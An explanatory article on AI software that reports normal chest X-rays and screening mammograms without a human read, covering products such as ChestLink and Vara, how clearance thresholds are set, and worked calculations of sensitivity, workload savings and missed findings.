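# AI that reports normal chest X-rays and mammograms with no human read

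## What it means to report an exam with no human read

Someone trained to interpret medical images, usually a radiologist, normally writes the report on a chest X-ray or screening mammogram. Some AI systems can now issue some of these reports alone. The software scores each exam for signs of disease. If the score is low enough, it reports the exam as normal and no clinician looks at the images. Otherwise the exam goes to a radiologist. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to do this for chest X-rays in March 2022. Autonomous Triage, from the Berlin company Vara, received it for mammograms in September 2026.

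A *cleared exam* is one that software classifies as normal and reports with no human read. The term also covers exams in a study that the software would have cleared but a radiologist read anyway. Reporting exams with no human read saves reading time, but if the software misses a tumour, no person looks at the image and could catch it.

### The ordinary path of a chest X-ray

A clinician requests the X-ray, a radiographer takes it, and the image waits in a queue until one person reads it and writes a report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that in the UK a human must sign that report, and that it must cover what the image implies for the patient as well as what it shows. Their example is a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal.

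Exams can wait a long time to be read. England's health service carried out 50.8 million imaging tests in the year to March 2026, according to NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026). X-rays were the most common type, with 1.88 million in March alone. The government's target is that no report should take longer than four weeks, but about 976,000 scans, or about 2% of the total, took more than a month in 2024, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology delays worst on record despite spend on private providers soaring* (2025). CT and MRI made up 434,000 of these, and the remaining half a million or more were X-rays, ultrasounds and other exams. The College blames staffing. Its *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the UK 32% short of the consultant radiologists it needs, or about 2,300 doctors.

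Many of the X-rays in the queue show nothing wrong, and the share depends on who is being X-rayed. The company Oxipit puts it at up to 80% in primary care. It can be higher among people who come for a preventive check-up. India Education Diary's *Moscow Outpatient Departments to Implement AI X-ray Interpretation* quotes Moscow's mayor, Sergey Sobyanin, as saying that 99% of fluorographies, a form of chest X-ray common in mass check-ups, show no disease.

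### The ordinary path of a screening mammogram

Breast screening programmes invite women who have no symptoms, and most in Europe have two people read each exam. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Germany. The study, PRAIM, used Vara's software, and Vara's chief technology officer is a co-author.

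A woman has four images taken, two of each breast. Two radiologists read them independently. If neither sees anything suspicious, she gets a normal result. If either does, the exam goes to a consensus conference, where both readers and a head radiologist discuss it. If the exam still seems suspicious after that, the programme recalls her, meaning it invites her back for further tests such as ultrasound or MRI, and sometimes a biopsy. Of the 461,818 women in PRAIM, 11.8% had an exam that went to consensus, 4.2% came back for tests and 0.6% turned out to have breast cancer.

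Breast screening programmes use a second reader because one reader misses cancers that two would find. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies and estimated that double reading finds 83% of cancers and single reading 75%, a difference of about one extra cancer for every 1,000 women screened. All three studies used film, which most European programmes have since replaced with digital images. The Commission's recommendation of double reading is conditional.

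Finding that extra cancer requires a great many second looks at healthy breasts. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports that English screening found 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women in 2024/25, or 9 per 1,000. Vara puts the share of screening mammograms that are normal at around 97%, though the figure depends on how normal is defined. In PRAIM, about 96% of women did not come back for tests, and more than 99% had no cancer found.

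Normal exams are quicker to read than abnormal ones, but perhaps by less than one would guess. To call an image normal, a radiologist has to check the whole image and rule everything out, and Nash and colleagues note that some people consider this harder than spotting disease. In Eisemann and colleagues' study, the software tagged 59% of exams as normal when it was supporting radiologists. The radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on each tagged exam and 67 seconds on each of the others, so the tagged exams took up a little under half of all reading time. That share might well have been larger without the software, since the radiologists could see the tag and may have hurried.

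### What software can do along the way

The oldest products use computer-aided detection (CADe) to mark a region of the image for the radiologist to inspect. According to Vara, CADe spread in breast imaging in the early 2000s and got a poor reputation because of its many false alarms. Later products also grade how suspicious the marked region is, which is called computer-aided diagnosis (CADx). The radiologist still reads the whole exam with both types of product.

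Software can also reorder the worklist so that the exams most likely to be abnormal come up first. This changes how long each patient waits, but not how many exams need reading. Software can go further and pre-fill a normal report for a radiologist to check and sign. ChestLink worked this way in its pilot hospitals, where Oxipit's medical staff and the hospitals' radiologists validated its reports, according to the company's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*.

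Breast screening uses two readers, so software can fit in more ways. In PRAIM, the software tagged likely normal exams and raised an alert when a radiologist called an exam normal after the software had scored it as highly suspicious. At least two radiologists still read every exam and could overrule the software. In the study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read as usual, and the software also sent any exam with its top risk score of 10 to the consensus meeting. This adds work in the hope of finding more cancer. Software can also replace one of the two readers, leaving a single radiologist on each exam. HealthManagement (2026) describes something close to this in Moscow, a form of double reading that combines AI triage with a radiologist's review.

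Finally, software can replace every reader of an exam it clears, meaning both radiologists for a mammogram and the one radiologist for a chest X-ray. Only this arrangement leaves exams with no human read.

Reporting an exam with no human read differs from other uses of AI more in workflow than in software. The same model could tag an exam as normal for two radiologists to check, or clear it without any human read. The model has to perform much better in the second case, because no radiologist is there to catch a wrong tag. But the second use could also reduce radiologists' workload much more. The Royal College of Radiologists found AI in use in 75% of UK radiology departments, and among those that use it to help interpret images, nearly three-quarters report no effect on their workload. This is roughly what one should expect when a human still reads every exam.

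Oxipit gives two reasons for automating only normal reports. Radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities, so the software reports only X-rays that any radiologist would call normal. Radiologists also know the patient's history, while the software has only the image. The first reason is a good one, but the second is also an argument against automating normal reports, as the example of the smoker with the cough shows.

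### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a hospital runs such software on 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 300 are abnormal. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Abnormal | Normal | All exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software clears the exam | 3 | 350 | 353 |
| Exam goes to a radiologist | 297 | 350 | 647 |
| All exams | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the percentage of exams that are abnormal, here 30%. *Sensitivity* is the percentage of abnormal exams that the software does not clear (297 of 300, or 99%). *Specificity*, also called the *normal reporting fraction*, is the percentage of normal exams that it clears (350 of 700, or 50%). The *negative predictive value* is the percentage of cleared exams that are normal (350 of 353, or 99.2%). The *cleared share* is the percentage of all exams that the software clears, here 35.3%.

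Low specificity is a less serious fault here than in most medical tests, where it gives healthy people false alarms. The 350 normal exams that the software failed to clear go to a radiologist, who would have read them anyway, so the main effect is that the hospital saves less time. The errors that can harm patients are the three abnormal exams in the top row, which the software cleared.

The negative predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, even though it seems like the most important number for a patient whose exam was cleared. If coin tosses decided which of 1,000 screening mammograms to clear, and 10 of the 1,000 had cancer, they would clear 495 normal exams and 5 cancers on average. The negative predictive value would be 99%, even with half the cancers missed. In the chest X-ray example, where disease is common, the same method would have a negative predictive value of only 70%.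 A high negative predictive value in a screening study therefore means very little without the sensitivity.

Filling in any cell of the table requires knowing which exams are truly abnormal. A study's *reference standard* is the judgement or later outcome used to decide this. It may be the majority view of several radiologists, a better scan, or what happens to the patient later. Mammography studies often wait and count *interval cancers*, those that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The three studies behind the European Commission's estimate waited one, two and three years, which is partly why the Commission lowered its confidence in the result. For chest X-rays, radiologists also have no agreed definition of "normal". As Nash and colleagues point out, what counts as normal in an old patient with chronic lung disease may not in a healthy young one,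 and studies have defined it differently.

### From eye screening to mammograms

The first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US medical regulator, the FDA, authorised in any field of medicine was for eye disease rather than radiology. On 11 April 2018 the FDA (2018) permitted the sale of IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary primary care clinic take the photographs, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. No clinician interprets the image. Patients with a positive result go on to an eye specialist, who checks for false alarms, but nobody checks the negative results for missed disease.

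The evidence came from a trial funded by the maker, IDx, and described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The reference standard used better images than the software had. Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures, three expert readers graded them by majority vote, and a separate scan measured the thickness of the retina. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% against that standard.

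An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed part of the gap to the reference standard. In the laboratory, experts had judged the same photographs that the software analysed, so disease that did not show on them could not count as a miss. In the trial, the thickness scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, and the expert readers had spotted it in only 6 of them from photographs. The same limitation applies to any chest X-ray study whose reference standard is a second look at the same X-ray.

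IDx-DR is a weaker precedent than it may appear. Fewer than half of people with diabetes were having their eyes examined on schedule, so for many the alternative to the software was no examination. A hospital that lets AI report normal chest X-rays is removing a reader it already has. IDx-DR also looks for only one disease, while a normal chest X-ray report has to cover everything visible in the chest. Eleven people in the IDx-DR trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The software flagged five of them and passed the other six, which was not a failure because it was not built to detect glaucoma.

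Autonomous reading has since become fairly routine in eye screening. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's count of more than 1,000 clinics and notes that a competitor, EyeArt, gained clearance in 2020. It also says the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, an arrangement it calls exceptional.

In 2020, Dembrower and colleagues used old Swedish mammograms to simulate a "no radiologist" stream for women with low AI scores, as summarised in the review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*. Autonomous reporting was certified for chest X-rays before mammograms. On 29 March 2022, DOTmed's *Oxipit awarded CE mark for first autonomous AI medical imaging application* reported the certification of ChestLink. It was certified in Class IIb, the second-highest of the four main risk classes in European device law. Oxipit called it the first approved AI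 imaging application to make diagnoses autonomously, which is true only if photographs of the eye do not count as medical imaging. The company expected fully autonomous use to begin in early 2023. The Swedish imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

Moscow started its pilot in May 2024, in outpatient clinics that perform about two million chest exams a year. When the software found nothing abnormal, its report went straight into the patient's electronic record. Specialists still read these exams at first. According to India Education Diary, the plan was for them to review each AI report within 48 hours until September, and for the patient to receive both versions.

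Vara's certificate, also in Class IIb, followed in September 2026. It covers organised screening but excludes women with symptoms. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that adoption depends on national guidelines and that no programme has to use the AI. Vara did not expect programmes to adopt it immediately.

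## How the software decides that an exam is normal enough to clear

These products all follow roughly the same steps. The software checks that it can handle the images, and neural networks then score them for signs of disease. A rule or another network combines the scores into one number for the whole exam. If that number is below a *threshold*, the software clears the exam.

### From image to report

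Developers build the software for certain kinds of image, so it must reject the rest. ChestLink clears only X-rays of standing adults, taken with the beam passing from back to front, so it can't clear exams of patients too ill to stand. Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, ran ChestLink on 10,000 X-rays of primary care patients in the Finnish city of Oulu. They also excluded pregnant women and images that were rotated, of poor quality or missing part of the lungs, which left 9,579 exams.

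Any exam the software does not read has to go to a radiologist, and there can be many. In the GEMINI study of breast screening in Aberdeen, the software's exclusion criteria kept it from reading 1,260 exams, about a tenth of those it received, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Transpara, a mammography product from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, could not score 296 of 7,829 Australian exams for technical reasons. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reports five cancers among those 296 women, three of which the radiologists caught. A system that treated a missing score as a low score would have cleared all five.

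A neural network learns from labelled images to turn a new image into one or more numbers. The chest X-ray product Lunit INSIGHT CXR3 produces ten suspicion scores from 0 to 100, one for each of ten abnormalities such as nodules, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Lunit did not design it to identify normal X-rays, so *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* defines its own normality score, which is 100 minus the highest of the ten. An X-ray that scored 12 for a nodule and less for everything else would have a normality of 88. The paper counts an exam as normal if its normality is above a set level, which means that all ten suspicion scores must be below a corresponding limit.

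With this rule, one suspicious finding stops an exam from being cleared, however clean the rest of the chest looks. But several faint signs count for no more than one, and anything outside the ten categories, such as a broken rib, gets no score. The next version, CXR4, added recent fractures. It also has a model for recognising normal X-rays directly, rather than just checking that no abnormality turned up, according to DI Europe's *Lunit INSIGHT CXR4 Gains CE-MDR Certification, Expands AI Capabilities for Chest Imaging*.

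Mammography software has to combine four images. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* (2024) describes a two-stage design. One network scores each image separately. Another calculates a probability of cancer for the exam from those scores, the woman's age, her earlier mammograms and what radiologists concluded from them.

Developers usually choose the threshold by deciding what sensitivity they want and finding the score that gives it on past exams with known outcomes. With a lower threshold, the software clears fewer exams but also misses less disease.

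According to Oxipit, when ChestLink clears an exam, it files a normal report in the hospital's information system and removes the exam from the radiologists' worklist. All other exams stay on the worklist, including X-rays with obvious disease and X-rays where the software could not rule out a tiny abnormality.

### Why doubtful exams go to a radiologist

It makes sense to accept many unnecessary reads to avoid a few misses, because an unnecessary read takes a radiologist a minute or so, while a missed disease may go untreated for months or years. In the Oulu study, ChestLink left nearly two-thirds of the normal exams (2,952) for radiologists to read.

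Software can also be better than radiologists on easy exams while being worse overall. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), a study funded by Vara, showed this with an earlier version of the company's software. The study used past mammograms from German screening, including exams from two sites that had supplied no training data. At those sites, the software alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist reading alone.

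Leibig and colleagues then simulated *decision referral*, in which the software decided only when its score was very low or very high, and the radiologists' original decisions stood for all other exams. This raised sensitivity to 89.8% and specificity to 94.3%, and the software dismissed about 63% of exams as normal.

Decision referral works because the software's mistakes are concentrated in the middle of its scale, where cancers and harmless dense tissue get similar scores. A randomly chosen cancer scored higher than a randomly chosen normal exam 95% of the time across all exams, and 98% of the time among the exams the software decided. Some of that improvement is automatic, since removing borderline cases makes any scoring method look better. More importantly, the software also outperformed the radiologists on the same exams.

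The result supports clearing exams less strongly than it might seem to, because the extra cancers came from the top of the scale, where the software flagged exams that one of the two original readers had passed. Dismissing low-scoring exams cannot find extra cancers. Leibig and colleagues also included only cancers that screening had found, not interval cancers, so they could not test how often the software would dismiss a cancer that both radiologists had missed.

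### ChestLink, Transpara and Vara

ChestLink has the simplest output of the three. It puts each exam into one of two classes, "high-confidence normal" or everything else, and Oxipit has tuned it heavily towards sensitivity. The share of normal X-rays it clears has ranged from 10% to 55% depending on the dataset, according to Keski-Filppula and colleagues, so a hospital cannot assume it will get the same result as another.

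Transpara grades exams on a scale from 1 to 10. It searches the images for suspicious specks of calcium and soft-tissue lesions and gives each suspicious region a score of up to 100. It then uses a look-up table to convert the highest region score to an exam score (Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*). ScreenPoint calibrated the table so that roughly 10% of exams get each score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. A score of 5 therefore means that an exam is near the middle of the ranking, not that the chance of cancer is 5% or 50%.

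Because the score is a ranking, a screening programme can predict its workload. If it cleared every exam with a score of 7 or less, it would clear about 70% of them, provided that the women it screens and the machines it uses resemble those in the calibration. In the Australian study, 10.6% of exams scored 10, close to the intended 10%. Any score can serve as the threshold. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, an early study, tested every threshold from 1 to 9.

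Transpara can also sort exams into three risk categories. ScreenPoint expects 0.25 cancers per 1,000 exams in the low category, 4 in the intermediate and 167 in the elevated, according to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*. The US regulator does not allow anyone to act on the category alone, even when it is low. The FDA (2024) cleared version 2.1.0 as an aid for physicians and warned that it should not replace their own review.

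Alström and colleagues found that Transpara's scores also vary between repeat images of the same lump. They X-rayed an artificial breast containing a lump that radiologists considered highly suspicious, taking five images at each setting and changing nothing between them. At the settings the machine would normally use, the lump's score ranged from 33 to 56, with a mean of 42. The current cut-off between low and intermediate risk is also 42, so the same lump could fall on either side of it. This was a single artificial lump, and the software learned from real breasts, so the variation in patients may be smaller. But if real exams vary even half as much, whether the software clears some of those near the threshold will depend on chance. This is a good reason to set the threshold well below the scores that cancers usually get.

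Vara uses separate models for its normal tags and its alerts. Its developers tuned the *normal triaging* model for high sensitivity, so that it would rarely tag a cancer as normal, and the *safety net* model for high specificity, so that it would rarely raise a false alarm. Each exam gets a score between 0 and 1. Leibig and colleagues tested an earlier version, which used a single score with a threshold at each end.

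For the version used in PRAIM, the developers set the thresholds on past German exams, aiming to tag 60% as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. Eisemann and colleagues report that the actual figures were 56.7% and 1.5%. The remaining exams, about 42%, got no label. In the newly certified mode, according to Vara (2026), a monitoring system called ATMON sets the threshold for each site, and at least one radiologist reads every exam that the software does not clear. A programme could therefore drop the second reader for these exams as well.

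### Earlier images and later ones

Radiologists compare a mammogram with the woman's previous ones, because a new or growing spot is more worrying than one that has looked the same for years. Mammography software increasingly does this too. In PRAIM, Vara's software combined the scores of the new images with those of earlier ones when available, and the current product can use up to three previous screening rounds. Transpara 2.1.0 also compares the regions it finds suspicious with earlier exams and adjusts them. Comparison doesn't help with women attending for the first time, who made up 17% of those in PRAIM.

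A radiologist's normal report is an imperfect training label, because radiologists miss some cancers. A network trained on those exams learns to treat missed cancers as normal. Vara's developers therefore confirmed the label with results from later screening rounds. In Leibig and colleagues' data, a normal exam counted only if the woman had come back at least 24 months later and still had no sign of cancer. This rule excludes some women who stopped attending or had reached the upper age limit, but it makes the remaining labels much more reliable.

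Chest X-rays have no equivalent, since most patients are not due back for another on a fixed date, so researchers often have to rely on the original report. In Oulu, Oxipit's text-analysis software translated the radiologists' reports and searched them for 75 kinds of finding. Among the exams that ChestLink had cleared, the text-analysis software wrongly marked 46 normal reports as abnormal, and people had to correct these by hand.

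### What counts as normal

For mammography software, "normal" roughly means that the woman does not have breast cancer. Leibig and colleagues counted exams with harmless findings as normal, along with some suspicious exams if further checks had ruled out cancer. Chest X-rays can show dozens of conditions, many of them old or trivial, so someone has to decide which ones make an exam abnormal.

The strict approach is to count an X-ray as normal only if it has no findings at all. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested ChestLink this way on 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists sorted the X-rays into critical, other remarkable, unremarkable and normal. The normal group excluded X-rays with chronic changes or harmless variations in anatomy. "Unremarkable" X-rays, which had minor findings of no consequence, counted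 as abnormal. The patients had a median age of 69, and only 28% of them had a normal X-ray. ChestLink cleared 28% of the normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the exams.

The looser approach also lets the software clear unremarkable X-rays. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), by the same group, tested this approach, also with X-rays from four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Two radiologists labelled each X-ray as remarkable or unremarkable. Louis Plesner told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that AI could have reported more than 20% of all the chest X-rays by itself. The study used different software, so the definition may not explain the whole difference from 7.8%. But it must explain a good part of it, since even perfect software could have cleared at most 28% under the strict definition.

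The definition also changes what counts as a miss. In Oulu, ChestLink cleared 156 exams in which the original radiologist had reported a finding. Two radiologists looked at these again and decided that 147 of the findings were insignificant or not really there, which left nine misses. The 147 included healed rib fractures, slight thickening of the lining of the lungs and small areas of collapsed lung. The table shows how much this affects the results. Its left-hand column is calculated from the study's counts.

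| | Every reported finding counts | Only significant findings count |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared exams | 1,701 | 1,701 |
| Misses among them | 156 | 9 |
| Abnormal exams in the study | 5,082 | 4,935 |
| Sensitivity | 96.9% | 99.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 90.8% | 99.5% |

The software cleared the same exams in both columns. Keski-Filppula and colleagues defend the right-hand column by arguing that a chest X-ray in primary care is meant to rule out treatable disease, and a healed rib is not treatable disease. This seems reasonable for most of the 147. The argument is weaker for findings that were visible only from the side. The software could not yet analyse side views, and the study classed everything that appeared only on them as insignificant, though a finding's importance to the patient does not depend on which images the software can process. Some of these findings were changes in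 the spine, but others were signs of possible fluid at the back of the lungs.

Reviewing only the cleared exams is also a problem. ChestLink had left 4,926 abnormal exams for radiologists, and many of these probably showed nothing worse than a healed rib either, but nobody reclassified them. If half of them had only insignificant findings, sensitivity would still be 99.6%, but the normal reporting fraction would fall from 36% to 24%, because the software would have failed to clear another 2,463 normal exams. The choice of definition may therefore have exaggerated the time savings more than the safety.

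Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to agree on a definition of "normal", and manufacturers to disclose the one they used in development and testing. They point out that patients who have just had surgery are particularly difficult, because their X-rays often look abnormal in ways a surgeon would expect, and the software would have to distinguish these expected changes from complications that need urgent treatment. It would be hard to write one rule that suits both these patients and a healthy 30-year-old.

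### What the software does not know about the patient

Software that analyzes only the image would treat two identical X-rays the same way, even if one patient had come for a work permit and the other was a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss. A radiologist who knows about the weight loss may look harder at a faint shadow, or be less willing to dismiss it. Even if the X-ray is completely clear, the radiologist may recommend a CT scan, because a chest X-ray can fail to show a lung cancer.

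Plesner thinks missing context helps explain why the software's mistakes in the 2024 study were often more serious for the patient than the radiologists' mistakes. HCPLive quotes his conclusion that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to issue normal reports without lowering the standard of care.

One reply is that the doctor who requested the X-ray knows the patient and can order a CT scan whatever the report says. In the workflow Nash and colleagues propose, that doctor can ask a radiologist for an opinion on any cleared exam, and Keski-Filppula and colleagues had something similar in mind. This would help the smoker only if his doctor realised that "normal" referred to the image alone. Nash and colleagues want reports labelled as produced by AI, which would make this more likely. A hospital could also use the symptoms on the request form to send certain patients to a radiologist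 regardless of the score. The software would then clear fewer exams, but this would deal with the smoker's case more reliably than a label.

The problem is smaller in breast screening, where the women have no known symptoms and even a radiologist has less clinical history to work from.

### Installing ChestLink in stages

Because results vary so much between hospitals, Oxipit does not recommend switching on autonomous reporting immediately. It says installation begins with an analysis of the hospital's past X-rays and their reports, perhaps a couple of years' worth, to estimate how many normal exams the software could clear there. Staff also review each exam that ChestLink would have cleared but the radiologist had reported as abnormal.

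The estimate is useful because the advertised figures are easy to misread. Oxipit has variously promised to automate up to 40% of normal X-rays and up to 40% of the reporting workload, which are very different claims. In Oulu, for example, ChestLink cleared 36% of normal exams, but these were only 18% of all exams.

In the next stage, supervised running, ChestLink processes new exams as they arrive while radiologists continue to report all of them. Staff from Oxipit and the hospital investigate any disagreements. Oxipit's descriptions of this stage differ slightly. In one, the software runs in the background, and in the other, it produces preliminary reports that staff monitor. Running in the background is the better test if radiologists would otherwise see the preliminary reports, because someone who has just read "normal" may be more inclined to agree.

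Supervised running also needs to last long enough. If a hospital checks 300 cleared exams and finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the usual upper limit is three divided by the number checked. A hospital that took 100 chest X-rays a day and cleared 18% of them would reach 300 in about 17 days, but it would need five and a half months to reach the 3,000 required to lower the limit to 0.1%. Two years of past X-rays would supply about 13,000 cleared exams, so the first stage is better for finding rare errors, while supervised running is better for finding problems with the hospital's current machines and patients.

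Both stages use the radiologist's report as the standard, so neither can reveal a finding that both the radiologist and the software missed. In the final stage, ChestLink reports cleared exams without supervision. Oxipit continues the periodic audits and provides a dashboard where staff can trace every automated report. But newly cleared exams have no radiologist's report for comparison, so no one can find a disagreement without going back to read the image.

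## How the threshold trades workload against missed findings

A hospital that raises the threshold saves reading time but misses more disease. How much of each depends on the software's sensitivity and specificity at each setting and on how many of the hospital's patients have something wrong with them.

### Two formulas

Write the prevalence as p, the sensitivity as Se and the specificity as Sp, all as fractions between 0 and 1. Normal exams make up 1 − p of the total, and the software clears a fraction Sp of them. Abnormal exams make up p of the total, and the software wrongly clears 1 − Se of them. The cleared share is the sum:

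cleared share = (1 − p) × Sp + p × (1 − Se)

Only the second term consists of misses, so dividing it by the sum gives the miss rate among cleared exams:

miss rate among cleared exams = p × (1 − Se) ÷ cleared share

This is the same as 100% minus the negative predictive value.

Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the first formula in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* and point out that for a very rare disease, the cleared share is roughly equal to the specificity. Where disease is common, the cleared share is much lower, because even perfect software could clear only the normal exams. Changing the threshold moves sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) in opposite directions but doesn't change prevalence (p), which depends on the patients.

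### Three settings in four Danish hospitals

*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* provides real numbers for the formulas. The study used consecutive X-rays from 1,961 adults with a median age of 72, and its two radiologists judged 1,231 of the X-rays (62.8%) remarkable. The software, Annalise.ai's Enterprise CXR, can detect up to 124 findings and treats 39 of them as unremarkable, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* For the study, the company rescaled the scores for the other 85 findings and used the highest as the exam's score.

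The researchers chose thresholds that gave sensitivities of 99.9%, 99.0% and 98.0%, and measured specificities of 24.5%, 47.1% and 52.7%, each with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The last four columns of this table are calculated from the published figures, so the number of misses could be off by one.

| Sensitivity | Normal exams cleared (of 730) | Abnormal exams cleared (of 1,231) | All cleared exams | Cleared share | Miss rate among cleared exams |
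|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 180 | 9.2% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 | 12 | 356 | 18.2% | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 | 25 | 410 | 20.9% | 6.1% |

Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* gives slightly smaller workload savings than the table: 9.1%, 17.5% and 19.6%. Those figures match the savings from normal exams alone. The table also counts abnormal exams that the software clears by mistake, because they leave the worklist too.

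Each step down in sensitivity is about one percentage point, but the second saves far fewer reads per missed abnormal exam than the first. Going from 99.9% to 99.0% clears another 176 exams, of which 11 are abnormal, so the hospitals save about 16 reads for each additional miss. Going from 99.0% to 98.0% clears only 54 more, of which 13 are abnormal. That saves about four reads per miss, which seems a very poor trade-off. The average miss rate of 6.1% makes this difference hard to see because it combines these 54 exams with 356 safer ones. A hospital choosing a threshold should look at the exams that the last step adds.

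### The same setting in a screening population

Most of the Danish patients had findings on their X-rays, unlike most people who come for a preventive check-up. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review about such check-ups, puts the share of chest X-rays that show disease at 1% to 20%.

Suppose a programme takes 100,000 chest X-rays, 1% of them abnormal, and uses the 99.0% setting. The software clears 10 of the 1,000 abnormal exams and 46,629 (47.1%) of the 99,000 normal ones. It therefore clears 46.6% of all exams, compared with 18.2% in the Danish hospitals, and about one in 4,700 cleared exams is a miss, compared with one in 30 there. If 20% of the exams were abnormal, the software would clear 37.9% of all exams, and about one in 190 cleared exams would be a miss.

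The software performs the same in the screening programme and the hospitals, missing 1% of abnormal exams in both. The *negative likelihood ratio*, (1 − Se) ÷ Sp, measures the software's effect separately from how common disease is in the population. Multiplying a patient's odds of disease by this ratio gives the odds after the software has cleared the exam. At the 99.0% setting the ratio is about 0.021, so clearance divides the odds by 47, whatever their starting value. At the 98.0% setting it divides them by only 26.

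Sensitivity and specificity would probably change with a different group of patients, although all this assumes they stay the same. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed where disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where disease is rare. Tests make most of their errors on people close to the dividing line between healthy and ill. Many hospital patients are far past that line, while in a screening programme more of the disease is early or mild. In one of their simulated examples, a test's sensitivity falls from 97% in a study of hospital patients to 72% in the general population.

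If the chest X-ray software's sensitivity fell from 99% to 90%, the screening programme would miss 100 abnormal exams instead of 10. But only 0.2% of cleared exams would be abnormal, so a brochure could still truthfully advertise a negative predictive value of 99.8%.

### Whether the software's misses are worse than a radiologist's

The Danish study also compared the kinds of mistake that software and radiologists make. The radiologists' original reports described 158 of the 1,231 remarkable X-rays as unremarkable, a sensitivity of 87.2%. The researchers raised the software's threshold until it also missed 158. One chest radiologist then graded every miss. This radiologist could see the patient's earlier X-rays but didn't know whether the software or the radiologist who wrote the original report had made the mistake.

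RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) defines a miss as *critical* if the grader would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked the patient's file to see whether someone had already acted on the finding, or stated in the report that the patient needed follow-up imaging. A miss is *clinically significant* if the grader would have reported the finding and expected some action, and *clinically insignificant* if the grader would have reported it and expected none. The percentages below are of all 1,231 remarkable X-rays.

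| Grade | Missed by the software | Missed by the reports | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 (2.2%) | 14 (1.1%) | 0.01 |
| Clinically significant | 51 (4.1%) | 44 (3.6%) | 0.46 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 (6.5%) | 100 (8.1%) | 0.11 |

The software made nearly twice as many critical misses, the only one of the three differences that chance would not easily explain. The researchers blame the missing clinical context and the software's lack of earlier images. A radiologist who sees that a scar has not changed in ten years may not mention it. The study would probably count that as a miss, but it does the patient no harm.

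This result is why Plesner thinks the software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist. In the study, the software made as many critical misses at 95.4% sensitivity as there were in the reports, and no more than that at higher sensitivities. All three settings in the earlier table are above 95.4%.

At 95.4% sensitivity, the software would miss about 57 exams. If 14 of these were critical, they would make up a quarter of the misses, compared with 17% when it missed 158 exams. Lowering the threshold may therefore remove trivial misses faster than critical ones, although the numbers are small enough that this could be chance. The software missed one critical finding, a barely visible fresh rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman, at every threshold. This was presumably the only miss at 99.9% sensitivity, since that figure allows only one.

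The comparison also depends on a single radiologist's grading, and another radiologist might have drawn the line between critical and significant differently. The crossover comes from one product in one group of mostly elderly patients, so 95.4% isn't a safe minimum for other software.

### Misses a radiologist would have made anyway

The hospital as a whole may not miss fewer findings even if the software has a low rate of critical misses at high sensitivity. The Danish comparison sets the software judging every exam against radiologists judging every exam. In practice, radiologists would still read the exams that the software had not cleared, and would still miss some findings in them. The software's misses would add to these, except where the radiologist would have missed the same finding.

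The radiologist had also missed the rib fracture, so letting the software clear that X-ray would have left the woman no worse off. But at the 98.0% setting the software also cleared the X-ray of a 67-year-old woman with a shadow on the lining of her lung that could have been a tumour. Her radiologist had spotted it and referred her for a CT scan, so relying on the software would have added a missed finding.

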